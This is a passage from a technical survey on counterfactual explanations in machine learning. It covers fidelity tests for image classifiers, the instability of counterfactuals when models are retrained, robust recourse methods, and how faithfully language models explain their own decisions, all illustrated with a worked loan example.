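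None of this produces a better explanation of an existing model. The new model's counterfactuals don't explain why the old model refused an applicant, since the two models may decide differently. Training a new model partly concedes Rudin's point that lenders should fix the model and not the explanation, but the new model is still a black box. It also gives the lender new control over the explanations. *Counterfactual Training* warns that model owners could steer them towards features that disadvantaged groups find harder to change, such as education.

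### Fidelity measures for images

Researchers who explain image classifiers have begun to include some of these concerns in their definition of "fidelity". Bender and colleagues (2025) argue that a realistic image can still be an adversarial example, because the smallest realistic change may exploit an irrelevant detail that the classifier reacts to. Their method, SCE, therefore trains a smoother copy of the classifier to guide the search for counterfactuals, but uses the original classifier to decide when to stop.

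The 2026 paper by Bender and colleagues sets three conditions for a faithful counterfactual:

1. **Realism:** it lies on the data manifold.
2. **Neighbourhood stability:** realistic inputs close to it also get the target decision. *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* (2026) applies a similar condition to classifiers of graphs.
3. **Alignment:** the change points straight across the local decision boundary, so that the cosine of the angle between the change and the perpendicular to the boundary is close to 1 or −1.

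These conditions are much stricter than fidelity in the sense of matching outputs. Our applicant's £36,000 counterfactual meets the first condition but fails the second, because it sits exactly on the boundary and the model would refuse £35,999. Any nearest counterfactual has this problem, so a lender who wants stability has to ask for more than the minimum, for example £37,000. The £36,000 counterfactual also fails the third condition, because changing income alone does not point straight across the boundary. With the features scaled by their median absolute deviations, the cosine between that direction and a change in a single feature is 0.63 for income, 0.32 for debt and 0.71 for years. Only a combined change in all three points straight across, and that is harder to understand. Bender and colleagues' own method, DiDAE, changes one learned feature at a time for clarity.

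Nobody can check the three conditions directly for real images, so Bender and colleagues use substitutes. The main one is the non-adversarial rate. They train a second classifier to imitate the first, and count how many of the counterfactuals that change the first classifier's decision also change the second's. They also measure "gain", which is how far the counterfactuals help to repair a classifier that relies on a misleading feature. A gain of 100 would mean that retraining removed all of its errors on a balanced test set. For the blond-hair classifier, the two measures disagree:

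| Method | Non-adversarial rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| DAE | 95.4% | 5.0 |
| FastDiME | 28.5% | 13.1 |
| SCE | 96.5% | 23.4 |
| DiDAE | 82.7% | 35.5 |

Bender and colleagues explain that the non-adversarial rate can mislead because a meaningless pattern that fools every classifier trained on the same data will also fool the second classifier and count as a success. They suspect that this raises the rate for SCE, which often painted masks and textures onto faces. They trust gain more, because training on a meaningless pattern does not improve the classifier. But gain measures whether an explanation is useful for repairs, so an accurate explanation of a classifier with nothing to repair would score zero.

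The non-adversarial rate can also penalise counterfactuals that are faithful to the model. If the lender's model approves a small pocket of applicants by accident, a second model trained to imitate it would probably not reproduce the pocket. The £500 cut in debt would then count as adversarial, even though the lender's model approves the applicant after the cut. An auditor who used the rate to filter counterfactuals would discard the best evidence of this flaw in the lender's model.

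Another experiment in the same paper shows how much a direct check can matter. Bender and colleagues trained a classifier to tell fireboats from lifeboats, using pictures selected so that it would rely on jets of water. To find out which visual features it used, they first predicted the effect of each edit with a simple linear stand-in for the classifier. The stand-in predicted 444 changed decisions for the water jet and 309 for a feature automatically labelled "hertfordshire". They then generated the edited images, ran the real classifier on them, and kept only the cases in which the decision changed and the intended feature moved in the right direction. That left 92 for the water jet and 4 for "hertfordshire".

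## Counterfactuals that fail when the model is retrained

An applicant who spends two years following a counterfactual may reapply to a different model, because lenders retrain their models as new data arrive. (Barocas and colleagues list a stable model among the assumptions behind counterfactuals.) Suppose our lender retrains, and the new model approves a loan when

I − 2D + 2Y ≥ 28,

with the same exception for high earners who are new in their jobs. The applicant now scores 30 − 12 + 4 = 22, so the new model refuses too. It accepts two of the three single changes:

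| Input | Old score (30 needed) | New score (28 needed) | New decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I = 36, D = 6, Y = 2 | 30 | 36 − 12 + 4 = 28 | approval |
| I = 30, D = 3, Y = 2 | 30 | 30 − 6 + 4 = 28 | approval |
| I = 30, D = 6, Y = 4 | 30 | 30 − 12 + 8 = 26 | refusal |

Only the change that was nearest by the scaled distance fails. An applicant who waited the two years would find that the new model requires a third. The other two changes still work because both models apply the same rule to people with exactly two years in the job, approving them when I − 2D is at least 24. This was lucky, since all three changes would have failed with a new threshold of 28.1.

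### Three sources of failure

The first source of change is new data, which may differ because the world has changed or because someone has corrected errors in the records. Applicants can also cause the change. If many people stay in a job only to qualify for a loan, without becoming more likely to repay it, time in the job becomes a worse predictor of repayment, and the next model may give it less weight, as our lender's did. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) found that counterfactuals often fail in this way because they recommend changes to features that don't cause the outcome.

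The second is chance in training. A neural network starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Training on the same data with another seed gives a network that is usually about as accurate but has a slightly different decision boundary.

The third is predictive multiplicity, where several models are about equally accurate but decide some cases differently. It doesn't require retraining. Both of our lender's formulas might have fitted its past loans equally well when it chose the first one.

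Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, asked how much further a person must go to satisfy two models f and g instead of one. For our applicant, the smallest change that satisfies both formulas is £6,000 more income, at a distance of 0.75 compared with 0.67 for the old model alone. They prove an upper limit on the average distance, taken over everyone whom at least one of the models refuses:

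average cost ≤ α · 8^(1−γ) · [A(f) + A(g) + average of |f(x) − g(x)|]^γ.

A(f) combines terms for the mistakes f makes among the people it refuses and for how far below the threshold those people score. The constants α and γ come from an assumption that people who score just below the threshold are also a short distance from approval. For linear models γ is 1, so the factor of 8 disappears.

The last term in the brackets measures how differently the two models score refused people. Two models with the same overall accuracy can score these people very differently. In the loan example, the gap between the two scores, each measured from its own threshold, is |Y − 2|. It is zero for our applicant and three for someone with five years in the job. The result is only an upper limit, so the cost can be high when the gap is large, but it doesn't have to be.

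Pawelczyk and colleagues then tested counterfactuals on two credit datasets, using sets of models whose accuracy was within five percentage points of the original's. With one exception, counterfactuals that a generative model had kept close to real cases stayed valid under a changed model more often than those chosen to be closest to the applicant, though they were further from the applicant. Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, also found realistic counterfactuals more stable, but against noise in the input. On the HELOC data, which come from applications for home-equity credit, no method kept more than about 15% of its counterfactuals valid when the model changed from a linear model to a random forest. Pawelczyk and colleagues say that multiplicity makes the model behind a counterfactual look "almost arbitrary".

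### How often counterfactuals fail

Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, trained a model on one dataset, computed counterfactuals, trained the same kind of model on a second dataset, and counted how many counterfactuals the second model refused. The pairs of datasets were bail decisions from 1978 and 1980, students in Jordan and Kuwait, and German credit records before and after corrections. For the search of Wachter and colleagues, the failure rates were:

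| Model | Bail, two years later | Students, other country | Credit, corrected records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98% | 66% | 4% |
| Random forest | 1% | 76% | 37% |
| Boosted trees | 0.5% | 57% | 24% |
| Support vector machine | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Small neural network | 91% | 50% | none found |
| Larger neural network | 0.1% | 30% | 0% |

These figures show that the failure rate can range from negligible to total, but they don't give a typical rate. The student data covered only 129 and 122 people, and replacing a Jordanian model with a Kuwaiti one is not routine retraining. Accuracy didn't predict failure either, since almost every bail counterfactual failed even though the two logistic regressions were 94% and 95% accurate.

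Rawal and colleagues also derive a formula for linear models. If counterfactuals land an average distance m beyond the boundary, and retraining moves the boundary a distance δ against the applicants, the share that fails is 1 − e^(−δ/m). For example, if retraining raises the threshold by one point, 63% fail when the average overshoot is one point, and 18% fail when it is five points. The formula assumes that the search is equally likely to stop at every step, which simplifies the algebra but may not hold for real searches.

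Much smaller changes to training can also invalidate counterfactuals. In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021) retrained neural networks 100 times with new seeds, and 100 times with the same starting weights but one case missing from the training data. A new seed invalidated between 30% and 77% of the counterfactuals that one search method had chosen for straight-line closeness, depending on which of six datasets was used. Removing one training case invalidated between 27% and 64%. On data about epileptic seizures, either change invalidated 94% of the counterfactuals from another search method.

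The most systematic figures come from Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), who tested the same counterfactuals against eight kinds of model change in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, including new seeds, resampled data, flipped labels and different network sizes. For each of four datasets, they made 200 changed versions of each of five networks. Averaged over all eight kinds of change, counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' search method remained valid 68% of the time on breast cancer data, 60% on wine quality, 59% on diabetes and 52% on HELOC.

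On the breast cancer data, retraining with only a new random seed left just 50% of the counterfactuals valid. Averaged across the datasets, new seeds changed fewer than 5% of the networks' ordinary predictions. The difference makes sense because a search for the smallest change stops near the decision boundary, where a small shift in the boundary matters most. If the boundary is equally likely to move in either direction, a counterfactual exactly on it has about an even chance of staying valid.

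### Preparing for the worst nearby model

Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, introduced ROAR, which looks for a counterfactual x″ that would survive the most unfavourable change in a permitted set Δ. It minimises

max over δ in Δ of miss(x″ under weights w + δ) + λ d(x, x″).

The method alternates between two searches:

1. Find the permitted change to the weights that does most harm to the current candidate.
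2. Move the candidate a small step that improves its output under those weights, with a penalty for distance from the applicant.
3. Repeat until the candidate settles.

Suppose our lender expects retraining to set the weight on years somewhere from 2 to 4 and change nothing else. The worst case for the applicant is a weight of 2, which leaves them eight points short of the threshold of 30. The nearest change that closes this gap is £8,000 more income, at a distance of 1.0. That is 1.5 times as far as the old model's nearest counterfactual, but an income of £38,000 meets the threshold under the old model, the actual new one and every model in the expected range.

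ROAR assumes that retraining changes the weights only a little. For a neural network it also needs a linear model, which it gets from LIME, so a surrogate comes back into the explanation. The results for neural networks were:

| Change in the data | Plain search: distance | Plain search: valid on new model | ROAR: distance | ROAR: valid on old model | ROAR: valid on new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
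| German credit, corrected | 0.55 | 47% | 1.83 | 78% | 72% |
| Small-business loans, later years | 3.78 | 52% | 4.90 | 98% | 97% |
| Students, another school | 10.09 | 48% | 21.05 | 100% | 97% |

The gains are large, but the distances also roughly tripled in the first row and doubled in the last. Upadhyay and colleagues prove an upper limit on the extra distance, though it is not very informative because, at a confidence of 87% or more, one of its terms alone exceeds the greatest distance between any two inputs.

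Other methods choose the set of rival models differently. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, protect against all models that fit the training data almost as well as the best one. They approximate this set by an ellipsoid around the best weights, and the worst score that any model in the ellipsoid gives to an input x′ is then

(score under the best model) − √(2ε · x′ᵀH⁻¹x′).

Here ε is the limit on how much worse than the best model another model may fit the data, and H describes how quickly the fit worsens as the weights change. The square root is a safety margin subtracted from the counterfactual's score, and it is larger where the data constrain the weights less. A counterfactual whose score still clears the threshold is valid for every model in the ellipsoid. For neural networks, the ellipsoid covers only changes to the last layer.

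*Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (Jabbari, 2026) allows rival models of different kinds, such as a decision tree and a neural network. The method repeatedly gives more weight to the rivals that the current candidate satisfies least, then searches again. It fails when the rivals' approval regions don't overlap, or when the overlap is too far away for the person to reach. In the paper's experiments, the method could help fewer people as the rivals became more diverse.

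### Looking for stable neighbourhoods

The formula for linear models suggests a simpler remedy: moving the counterfactual further past the boundary. Black and colleagues prove that this can fail in neural networks, because moving away from one part of the boundary may bring the input closer to another. The loan model's exception creates the same problem. Our applicant's score gets safer as income rises towards £40,000, but a retrained model that applied the exception from £39,000 would refuse them just below £40,000. In the experiments, distance from the original case explained at most 17% of the variation in how often counterfactuals failed, and 6% or less on five of the six datasets.

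Their own method, Stable Neighbor Search, looks for inputs where the network is confident and its output changes slowly. The reasoning comes from a theorem that limits how far retraining the top layer can shift the local boundary. The limit is tighter where the network's output is less sensitive to its input. The theorem doesn't cover changes to other layers, and it doesn't bound the failure rate itself. The search takes a finished counterfactual and looks within a set radius for the x′ that maximises

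∫₀¹ σ(t·x′) dt,

where σ is the network's probability of the target decision. In practice, it adds up the probabilities at ten points on the line from an all-zero input to x′. A high total means that the probability is high along most of the line and doesn't depend on a sudden jump at the end.

| Data | Failed after new seed: closest counterfactual | Failed after new seed: stable neighbour | Distance: closest counterfactual | Distance: stable neighbour |
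|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 56% | 6% | 4.49 | 6.23 |
| Seizures | 77% | 13% | 8.23 | 9.60 |
| Fetal heart traces | 49% | 0% | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Warfarin doses | 30% | 0% | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| HELOC | 61% | 0% | 0.11 | 1.71 |
| Taiwanese credit | 72% | 4% | 2.65 | 4.68 |

Stable neighbours are usually closer to the original input than the realistic counterfactuals Black and colleagues compared them with, and the paper describes their distance as low. But on HELOC the stable neighbour was more than fifteen times as far from the applicant as the closest counterfactual.

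RobX, another method of this type, makes small random changes to a candidate and runs the model on each altered copy. It then subtracts the standard deviation of the outputs from their average. If the result is too low, it moves the candidate towards a past case that passes the same test.

### Guarantees and what they cover

Some methods certify a counterfactual against specified kinds of model change. RNCE lets every weight in the network vary within a small interval and calculates the range of possible outputs. If the whole range is on the approval side, the counterfactual is valid for every network within those intervals. APΔS draws 1,378 randomly perturbed copies of the network and checks that they all approve. If 0.5% of all such copies would refuse, the chance that the sample contained none of them would be 0.995^1378, or 0.1%. BetaRCE retrains the model on resampled data, 32 times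 in the benchmark, and estimates a lower limit on the probability that a future model retrained this way will approve. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) derives a similar limit for a model change of a given size.

Kostrzewa and Zięba compared several of these methods. On HELOC, averaged over all eight kinds of change, they found:

| Method | Prepares for | Survived | Distance |
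|---|---|---|---|
| Plain search | nothing | 52.1% | 0.435 |
| Nearest suitable past case | nothing | 83.1% | 0.858 |
| ROAR with LIME | worst change to a local linear model | 92.7% | 0.477 |
| APΔS | random small changes to the weights | 94.7% | 0.363 |
| BetaRCE | retraining on resampled data | 97.8% | 0.920 |
| RNCE | every small change to the weights | 99.2% | 0.948 |
| RobX, balanced | unstable neighbourhoods | 100.0% | 0.959 |
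| RobX, strict | unstable neighbourhoods | 100.0% | 1.367 |

The safest methods roughly double or triple the distance between the input and its counterfactual. APΔS beats the plain search on both measures, which also means that the plain search wasn't finding the smallest changes to the input. But its performance depends on the data and on how the model changes. On the breast cancer data, its counterfactuals survived 94% of small random changes to the weights but only 11% of new seeds.

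The certificate covers only small changes to the weights, so this doesn't contradict it. For the breast cancer networks, minor updates changed each weight by at most about 0.008, and APΔS used that as its limit. The weights of networks trained from different seeds differed by more than 0.6, although their predictions were similar. When Kostrzewa and Zięba required robustness over the larger range, APΔS found no counterfactual for any of the cases they tried. RNCE's counterfactuals did survive retraining, but Kostrzewa and Zięba attribute this to the retraining procedures they happened to use.

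The benchmark doesn't test change over time, because all its retrained models use data from the same period and population, apart from deliberately flipped labels. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) shows that even robust methods fail when the data follow a trend, and gets better results by estimating the trend from past data.

### What instability shows

A counterfactual that was true of the original model stays true after retraining. "With four years in the job you would have got the loan" describes what that model would have done with a particular input, and anyone with a copy of it can still check. The claim that fails is the prediction that an applicant who reaches four years in the job will get the loan, because it depends on a model that didn't exist when the prediction was made.

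Rawal and colleagues treat such advice as a promise that the decision maker ought to honour. A lender could keep that promise without a new search method by approving everyone who meets an old counterfactual within two years, whatever the new model predicts. The lender would then bear the risk of retraining, including having to make some loans that the new model classifies as bad, so it might prefer to give more cautious advice.

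Instability also undermines claims about the data. If two formulas fit past loans equally well but only one approves this applicant with four years in the job, the loan data don't show whether four years is enough. Pawelczyk and colleagues quote the statistician Leo Breiman, who asked how anyone could tell which of several equally good models correctly explains the process behind the data. No one can tell this from a counterfactual, because it describes only one of the models.

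A counterfactual that fails when the model is retrained without one other person's record, or with a different random seed, seems a poor account of the decision even if it correctly describes the original model. People who ask why they were refused want to know what about their case led to the refusal. On the German credit data, removing one person from the training set invalidated 36% of the closest counterfactuals.

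The objection doesn't show that the counterfactual misdescribes the model, though it is right about what many applicants want. Unlike a surrogate that gets a case wrong, an unstable counterfactual is right about the model that made the decision and wrong about a different one. If the deployed model's boundary depends heavily on chance, an accurate description of it will too, as with the accidental pocket of approvals. Black and colleagues conclude that "good explanations require good models to begin with".

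The objection does succeed against a lender that presents the counterfactual as its policy. "We approve people like you after four years in the job" is a claim about how the lender trains and chooses models, and one model's outputs for the original and altered applications can't support it. The lender could test the claim by retraining 100 times and reporting how many of the models approve the altered application. It should also report how many refuse the original, because for some people the refusal depends on the random seed used in training.

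Multiplicity gives some support to Rudin's advice to use interpretable models, but not to her charge that explanations misdescribe the model. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, point out that when many models perform about equally well, accuracy can't justify choosing one over another. A lender with such a choice could pick a model that people can understand.

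### Whether robust counterfactuals are less exact

A robust counterfactual can still be true of the deployed model. An income of £38,000 gives our applicant a score of 38 − 12 + 6 = 32 under the old formula, which is above 30. But some methods produce counterfactuals that are false even for the deployed model. On the wine data, only 72.8% of the counterfactuals from ROAR with LIME were valid for the deployed network, because the method had optimised them against a linear approximation of it. Kostrzewa and Zięba's survival rates exclude these failures, and counting them lowers ROAR's rate on that dataset from 93.1% to 67.8%. Running the deployed model once on each counterfactual would catch these errors.

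Robust methods, however, deliberately give up the minimality claim. The old model would have approved the applicant at £36,000, so £38,000 isn't the smallest sufficient income, and an applicant who takes it for the model's threshold will be wrong by £2,000. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) shows that requiring more agreement among classifiers, which makes counterfactuals more robust, also moves them further from the decision boundary.

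Robustness can also change which features the explanation mentions. The old model's nearest counterfactual was two more years in the job, but the robust one is a higher income, because the weight on years might change. The robust answer is better advice, but it leaves out how much weight the old model gave to time in the job. A lender could give both and label them: "This time, two more years in your job would have been enough. If you apply again, our rules may have changed, and an income of £38,000 would be a safer target."

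## Counterfactuals written by language models

Nearly all the search methods described so far query the model before they return a counterfactual, but a language model can write one without this step. Suppose our lender uses a language model to assess written applications. The model refuses our applicant and, when the applicant asks why, replies that an income of £36,000 would have been enough. This reply is an untested prediction of how the model would respond to another application, although it looks like a counterfactual explanation.

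In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) give an example of a model wrongly predicting its own answer. They gave a Llama model with 70 billion parameters a word problem about a parcel that starts at 2 pounds, triples in weight, gains 2 pounds and then doubles. The model correctly answered 2 × (3 × 2 + 2) = 16. They then told it to revise the problem so that it would answer 25, and it raised the starting weight to 3 pounds. Given the revised problem, it answered 26. The counterfactual is false because the model didn't answer 25, regardless of the correct answer, which is 22.

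A counterfactual written by a language model can also mislead when someone does run it through the model being explained. Suppose we want to know how much a classifier's star rating for a restaurant review depends on the service. The review, adapted from an example in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023), praises the "excelent" lobster and the decor but complains of a rude waiter. A language model rewrites it with a friendly waiter and also corrects the spelling. The predicted rating rises from 3 stars to 4.5, but some of that rise may come from the corrected spelling.

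The pointwise claim is true, since the classifier does give the two texts those ratings. But if correcting the spelling alone would have raised the rating to 3.5, the friendly waiter accounts for only one star of the increase. Such side effects are common. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos when it rewrote a text, whatever it was asked to change.

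### Models asked about their own decisions

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, proposed testing language models' explanations of their own answers for self-consistency. In the test for counterfactuals, the model classifies a text, edits it to reverse the classification, and then classifies the edited text to check whether the classification changed. They found that the most faithful kind of explanation varied with the model and the task. For sentiment classification, counterfactuals were the most faithful with Llama 2, but lists of important words were the most faithful with Mistral.

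Dehghanighobadi and colleagues ran a similar test on seven models and six datasets. These are the percentages of counterfactuals that were valid for five of the models:

| Task | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Mistral 24B | Gemma 27B | DeepSeek-R1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 42 | 94 | 98 | 99 | 92 |
| Sentiment of financial tweets | 65 | 88 | 82 | 75 | 77 |
| Loans, medical treatment and similar decisions | 33 | 90 | 84 | 84 | 84 |
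| Whether one sentence follows from another | 61 | 87 | 84 | 23 | 72 |
| Whether a person earns over $50,000 | 6 | 67 | 53 | 100 | 34 |
| School mathematics | 4 | 13 | 0 | 6 | 3 |

The mathematics task is harder partly because the model has to reach one exact number. On tasks with only two possible answers, a careless edit can reverse the decision by luck. According to the paper's text, smaller models produce valid counterfactuals more often than larger ones, but its results show the larger Llama model doing so more often on all six tasks.

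The test is informative only if the model sees the edited text in a new conversation. When Dehghanighobadi and colleagues kept the earlier exchange in the conversation, Mistral 24B's validity on mathematics rose from 0% to 86%. That exchange contained the target number, so the model may simply have repeated it. The test is weaker in the same way when an applicant asks "and would you approve me at £36,000?" in the same chat.

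### Validity against minimality

Checking minimality is normally impossible for text, because nobody can run a model on every possible text. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided this problem by using questions with only two to four facts, each with a limited list of values. They asked seven models about every combination (1,920 for income, 1,600 for house prices and 1,936 for heart disease). This gave them each model's whole decision boundary, from which they could find the true nearest counterfactual for every case.

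Distance in this study is the change in each feature divided by that feature's range, averaged over the features. The heart disease task has four features, and blood pressure ranges from 110 to 180, so lowering it from 130 to 110 is a distance of (20/70)/4 = 0.071. If lowering it to 120 would have been enough to change the prediction, the nearest counterfactual is 0.036 away, and the excess distance is also 0.036.

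Mayne and colleagues asked each model for a counterfactual in two ways, once without any restriction and once with an instruction to make the smallest change that would work. Averaged over the seven models, the results were:

| Task | Valid, no restriction | Excess distance, no restriction | Valid, smallest change | Excess distance, smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 0.13 | 36% | 0.02 |
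| House prices | 96% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 0.36 | 27% | 0.02 |

With no restriction on the size of the change, the models mostly made larger changes than necessary. When OpenAI's o3 had to describe a house that it would price above $1.5 million, it chose the largest possible value for every feature in 46% of cases. That counterfactual is true, but it shows almost nothing about where o3's decision changes. When the models had to find the smallest change that would alter their decision, they usually changed too little, and the decision stayed the same. No model found the exact nearest counterfactual in more than 32% of cases on any task.

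The excess distances in the last column are misleadingly small because the average covers only valid counterfactuals, and a small edit is valid only if the case was already close to the boundary.

Mayne and colleagues also looked for the cause:

- **Unstable decisions** don't explain it. They reworded the income question 50 times for one Llama model, and 91.4% of its failed counterfactuals failed under every wording.
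- **Poor arithmetic** doesn't explain it either, at least for the reasoning models. Asked which of four cases was closest to a given one, o3 was right every time and the two DeepSeek models at least 98% of the time.
- **Failure to predict their own answers** is the likeliest cause. In 30 of its written reasoning traces, the larger DeepSeek model never explicitly tried to predict what it would answer itself, and often referred to the boundary of some external model.

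Telling that model to predict its own answers for at least five candidate counterfactuals barely helped. Validity on house prices rose from 21.4% to 23.3%, and the excess distance grew. Mayne and colleagues suggest that training gives models no incentive to predict their own behaviour in other conversations.

### Evidence from 2026

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. With a plain prompt, the share of valid counterfactuals for film reviews rose from 3% for the smallest Llama to 82% for the largest, and from 17% to 94% for Qwen. Each doubling of model size added about 12 percentage points across the two tasks.

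Kalyvas and colleagues also tried asking the model to list the words behind its decision and then change only those. This usually kept the edited text closer to the original and more often placed the edits in passages that people had marked as evidence. Compared with the plain prompt, it raised validity in 11 of their 20 comparisons but lowered it for the three largest Qwen models on both tasks. They nonetheless conclude that it lowered faithfulness, by which they mean validity. Agreement with people's markings is weak evidence about the model, which may rely on words that people would ignore.

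Rates were much lower on medical questions. *Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) asked six models to alter exam cases so that a specific other answer would become correct. Only 228 of 900 attempts (25.3%) were valid. In one success, MedGemma 27B raised a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg, which raised the correct dose of heparin from 1,500 to 3,000 units. In one failure, GPT-4o mini changed a patient with bowel disease from a man to a woman, but its answer stayed the same. MedGemma had the highest rate of valid attempts, 63.3%, although it answered 87.1% of the original questions correctly.

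These rates aren't directly comparable with the others, because a counterfactual also had to be plausible and limited in scope to count. Language models judged plausibility without a clinician checking them. GPT-4o mini made most of these judgments, including some about its own attempts. The target was the first answer option that differed from the model's own answer, so for some questions there may have been no small change that would produce it.

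*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a better result for self-explanations in general. It measures whether a model's explanation helps a second model predict the first model's answers to related inputs. The explanations raised prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Explanations from larger Qwen 3 models helped more, but proprietary models showed no clear trend with size.

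This is compatible with the failures that Mayne and colleagues found. If the lender's language model gives £36,000 as the income that would have been enough when the true figure is £39,000, the counterfactual is false, but the applicant has learned that income matters. The newest model Mayne and colleagues tested dates from early 2025, and current models may well place the boundary more accurately. But an applicant still couldn't tell from better average accuracy whether the counterfactual in their own letter is true.

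### Explaining a classifier with edited text

Gat and colleagues use a language model to explain a different model. The language model edits texts, and the classifier under study then runs on them, so the pointwise claims are safe. What they want to know is how much a concept such as service affects the classifier's output. For a single text, their estimate is the output on the edited text minus the output on the original. The average effect of changing a concept C from c to c′ is

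effect(C) = E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)],

where f is the classifier, X is a text, and "do" means setting the concept to that value while leaving its causes alone. This differs from comparing existing reviews of good and bad service, which may differ in other ways too.

They call an explanation method order-faithful if, for any two changes C₁ and C₂, its expected scores satisfy

score(C₁) > score(C₂) if and only if effect(C₁) > effect(C₂).

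The scores have to put the concepts in the order of their true effects, but they don't have to equal those effects. A method that gives service 10 and noise 4 ranks them correctly if their true effects are 0.8 and 0.3 stars. Gat and colleagues treat correct ranking as a necessary condition for faithfulness, since a method that ranks the concepts wrongly can't be describing how the classifier reaches its predictions.

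By their theorem, explanations built from approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful, and any method that relies only on observed texts, outputs and concept labels will fail in some situation.

Gat and colleagues prove that the expected scores from approximate counterfactuals rank effects correctly. They define an approximate counterfactual as a text on which the classifier's output equals its output on the perfect counterfactual plus an error ε with mean zero. The errors vanish when averaged over the data, so the expected score equals the true effect.

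An example shows why the other methods can fail. Suppose that in every dinner review the waiter is rude, and in every lunch review the waiter is friendly. One classifier adds two stars for a friendly waiter. Another ignores the waiter and adds two stars for lunch. Both add one star for a quiet room. The two classifiers give every existing review the same rating, so a method that sees only those reviews and ratings must explain both in the same way. But service matters more than noise to the first classifier and not at all to the second. Editing a dinner review to make the waiter friendly would tell them apart. (The general proof builds its second classifier in the same way, although two of the signs in the printed version need swapping.)

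### What the theorem assumes

The argument depends mainly on the assumption that errors average zero. If the language model also changes dinner to lunch whenever it makes the waiter friendly, its edits can't separate the two classifiers any better than the existing reviews can. The error is also measured in the classifier's output, so the same edits may satisfy the assumption for a classifier that ignores spelling but violate it for one that doesn't. If the average errors for two concepts aren't zero, the ranking of the concepts is guaranteed to be correct only when those errors differ by less than the true effects do.

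The method also needs a causal graph, a diagram of which concepts influence which, and it must be possible to work out the effect from that graph. The graph determines which concepts the language model should hold fixed. In one of Gat and colleagues' examples, a patient describes a cough, a sore throat and a loss of taste, and the cough may have caused the sore throat. An edit that measures the direct effect of the cough should leave the sore throat unchanged, while one that measures the total effect should sometimes make the sore throat milder along with the cough. When they asked GPT-4 for the total effect, one of its two edits clearly eased the sore throat and the other hardly changed it.

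Finally, the theorem is about averages, so it doesn't guarantee that the estimate for any one review is right. An applicant who wants to know about a single decision needs a guarantee for the individual case.

Gat and colleagues tested the method on CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews that people had edited to change the food, service, ambiance or noise. They compared each method's estimated effects with those of the human edits, for five classifiers and 24 kinds of change. Averaged over three distance measures, the error was 0.32 for ChatGPT without examples and 0.28 for a small model trained on human edits. Their best alternative, which uses a similar existing review instead of a generated one, had an error of 0.52, and choosing a random review with the new value of the concept had an error of 0.66. Generated edits therefore had less than half the error of random choice, but the remaining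 error was still substantial.

### Newer tests of concept effects

Reber and colleagues address side effects like the corrected spelling by rewriting the text twice, first to change the concept and then to change it back, and comparing the two rewritten versions. They study reward models, which score a language model's responses during training, but the method also works for the restaurant review. There, the second rewrite restores the rude waiter but keeps the correct spelling, and it gets a rating of 3.5. The difference between the two ratings, 4.5 − 3.5 = 1 star, is the true effect of the service.

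They prove that this gives the right average effect, assuming that the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and that they add to the score independently of everything else. The side effects wouldn't cancel out if, for example, the classifier lowered the score more for bad spelling in complaints than in praise.

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, object that human edits only approximate the true counterfactuals. They build artificial data in which they know what caused each text. A set of equations determines the concepts, such as a job candidate's education and experience, and a language model writes a CV from these concepts, a template and a persona. To make a counterfactual, they change one concept, use the equations to update the concepts that depend on it, and have the model write the CV again with the same template and persona.

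Order-faithfulness can be scored for individual texts by counting how often a method correctly ranks the effects of two changes. In tests of explanations of five models on CVs, descriptions of illness and accounts of workplace violence, methods that match existing texts did best overall. Generated edits had done best on CEBaB, so the choice between the two seems to depend on the data. Even the best methods left substantial room for improvement.

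The reference effects are exact only for this artificial data. If the language model writes in a more polished style when the candidate has more education, the polish counts as part of the effect of education under Toker and colleagues' definition of the data. The reference effects therefore don't show whether a classifier of real CVs responds to education or to style.

### Which repairs work

The simplest way to deal with false self-generated counterfactuals is to test each one by giving it to the model in a new conversation. If the decision doesn't change as predicted, the lender can discard the counterfactual and ask for another. If the model's answers vary from run to run, the lender should repeat the test and report how often the decision changes. If each attempt had a 20% chance of being valid, as on house prices, ten independent attempts would produce at least one valid counterfactual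 89% of the time, although attempts by one model probably resemble each other.

Our lender could also skip the self-explanation and run the language model on the same application ten times, with incomes of £31,000, £32,000 and so on up to £40,000, to find the lowest of those incomes at which the model approves it. This doesn't depend on whether the model can predict its own behaviour. But a smaller change of another kind, such as a different phrase in the applicant's covering letter, might also have worked, and this test wouldn't find it.

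For edits to a concept, averaging ten samples from ChatGPT reduced its error on CEBaB only from 0.32 to 0.29. Independent random errors would have shrunk to about a third of their size, so most of the remaining error probably comes from biases that the edits share, or from peculiarities in the human edits used for comparison.

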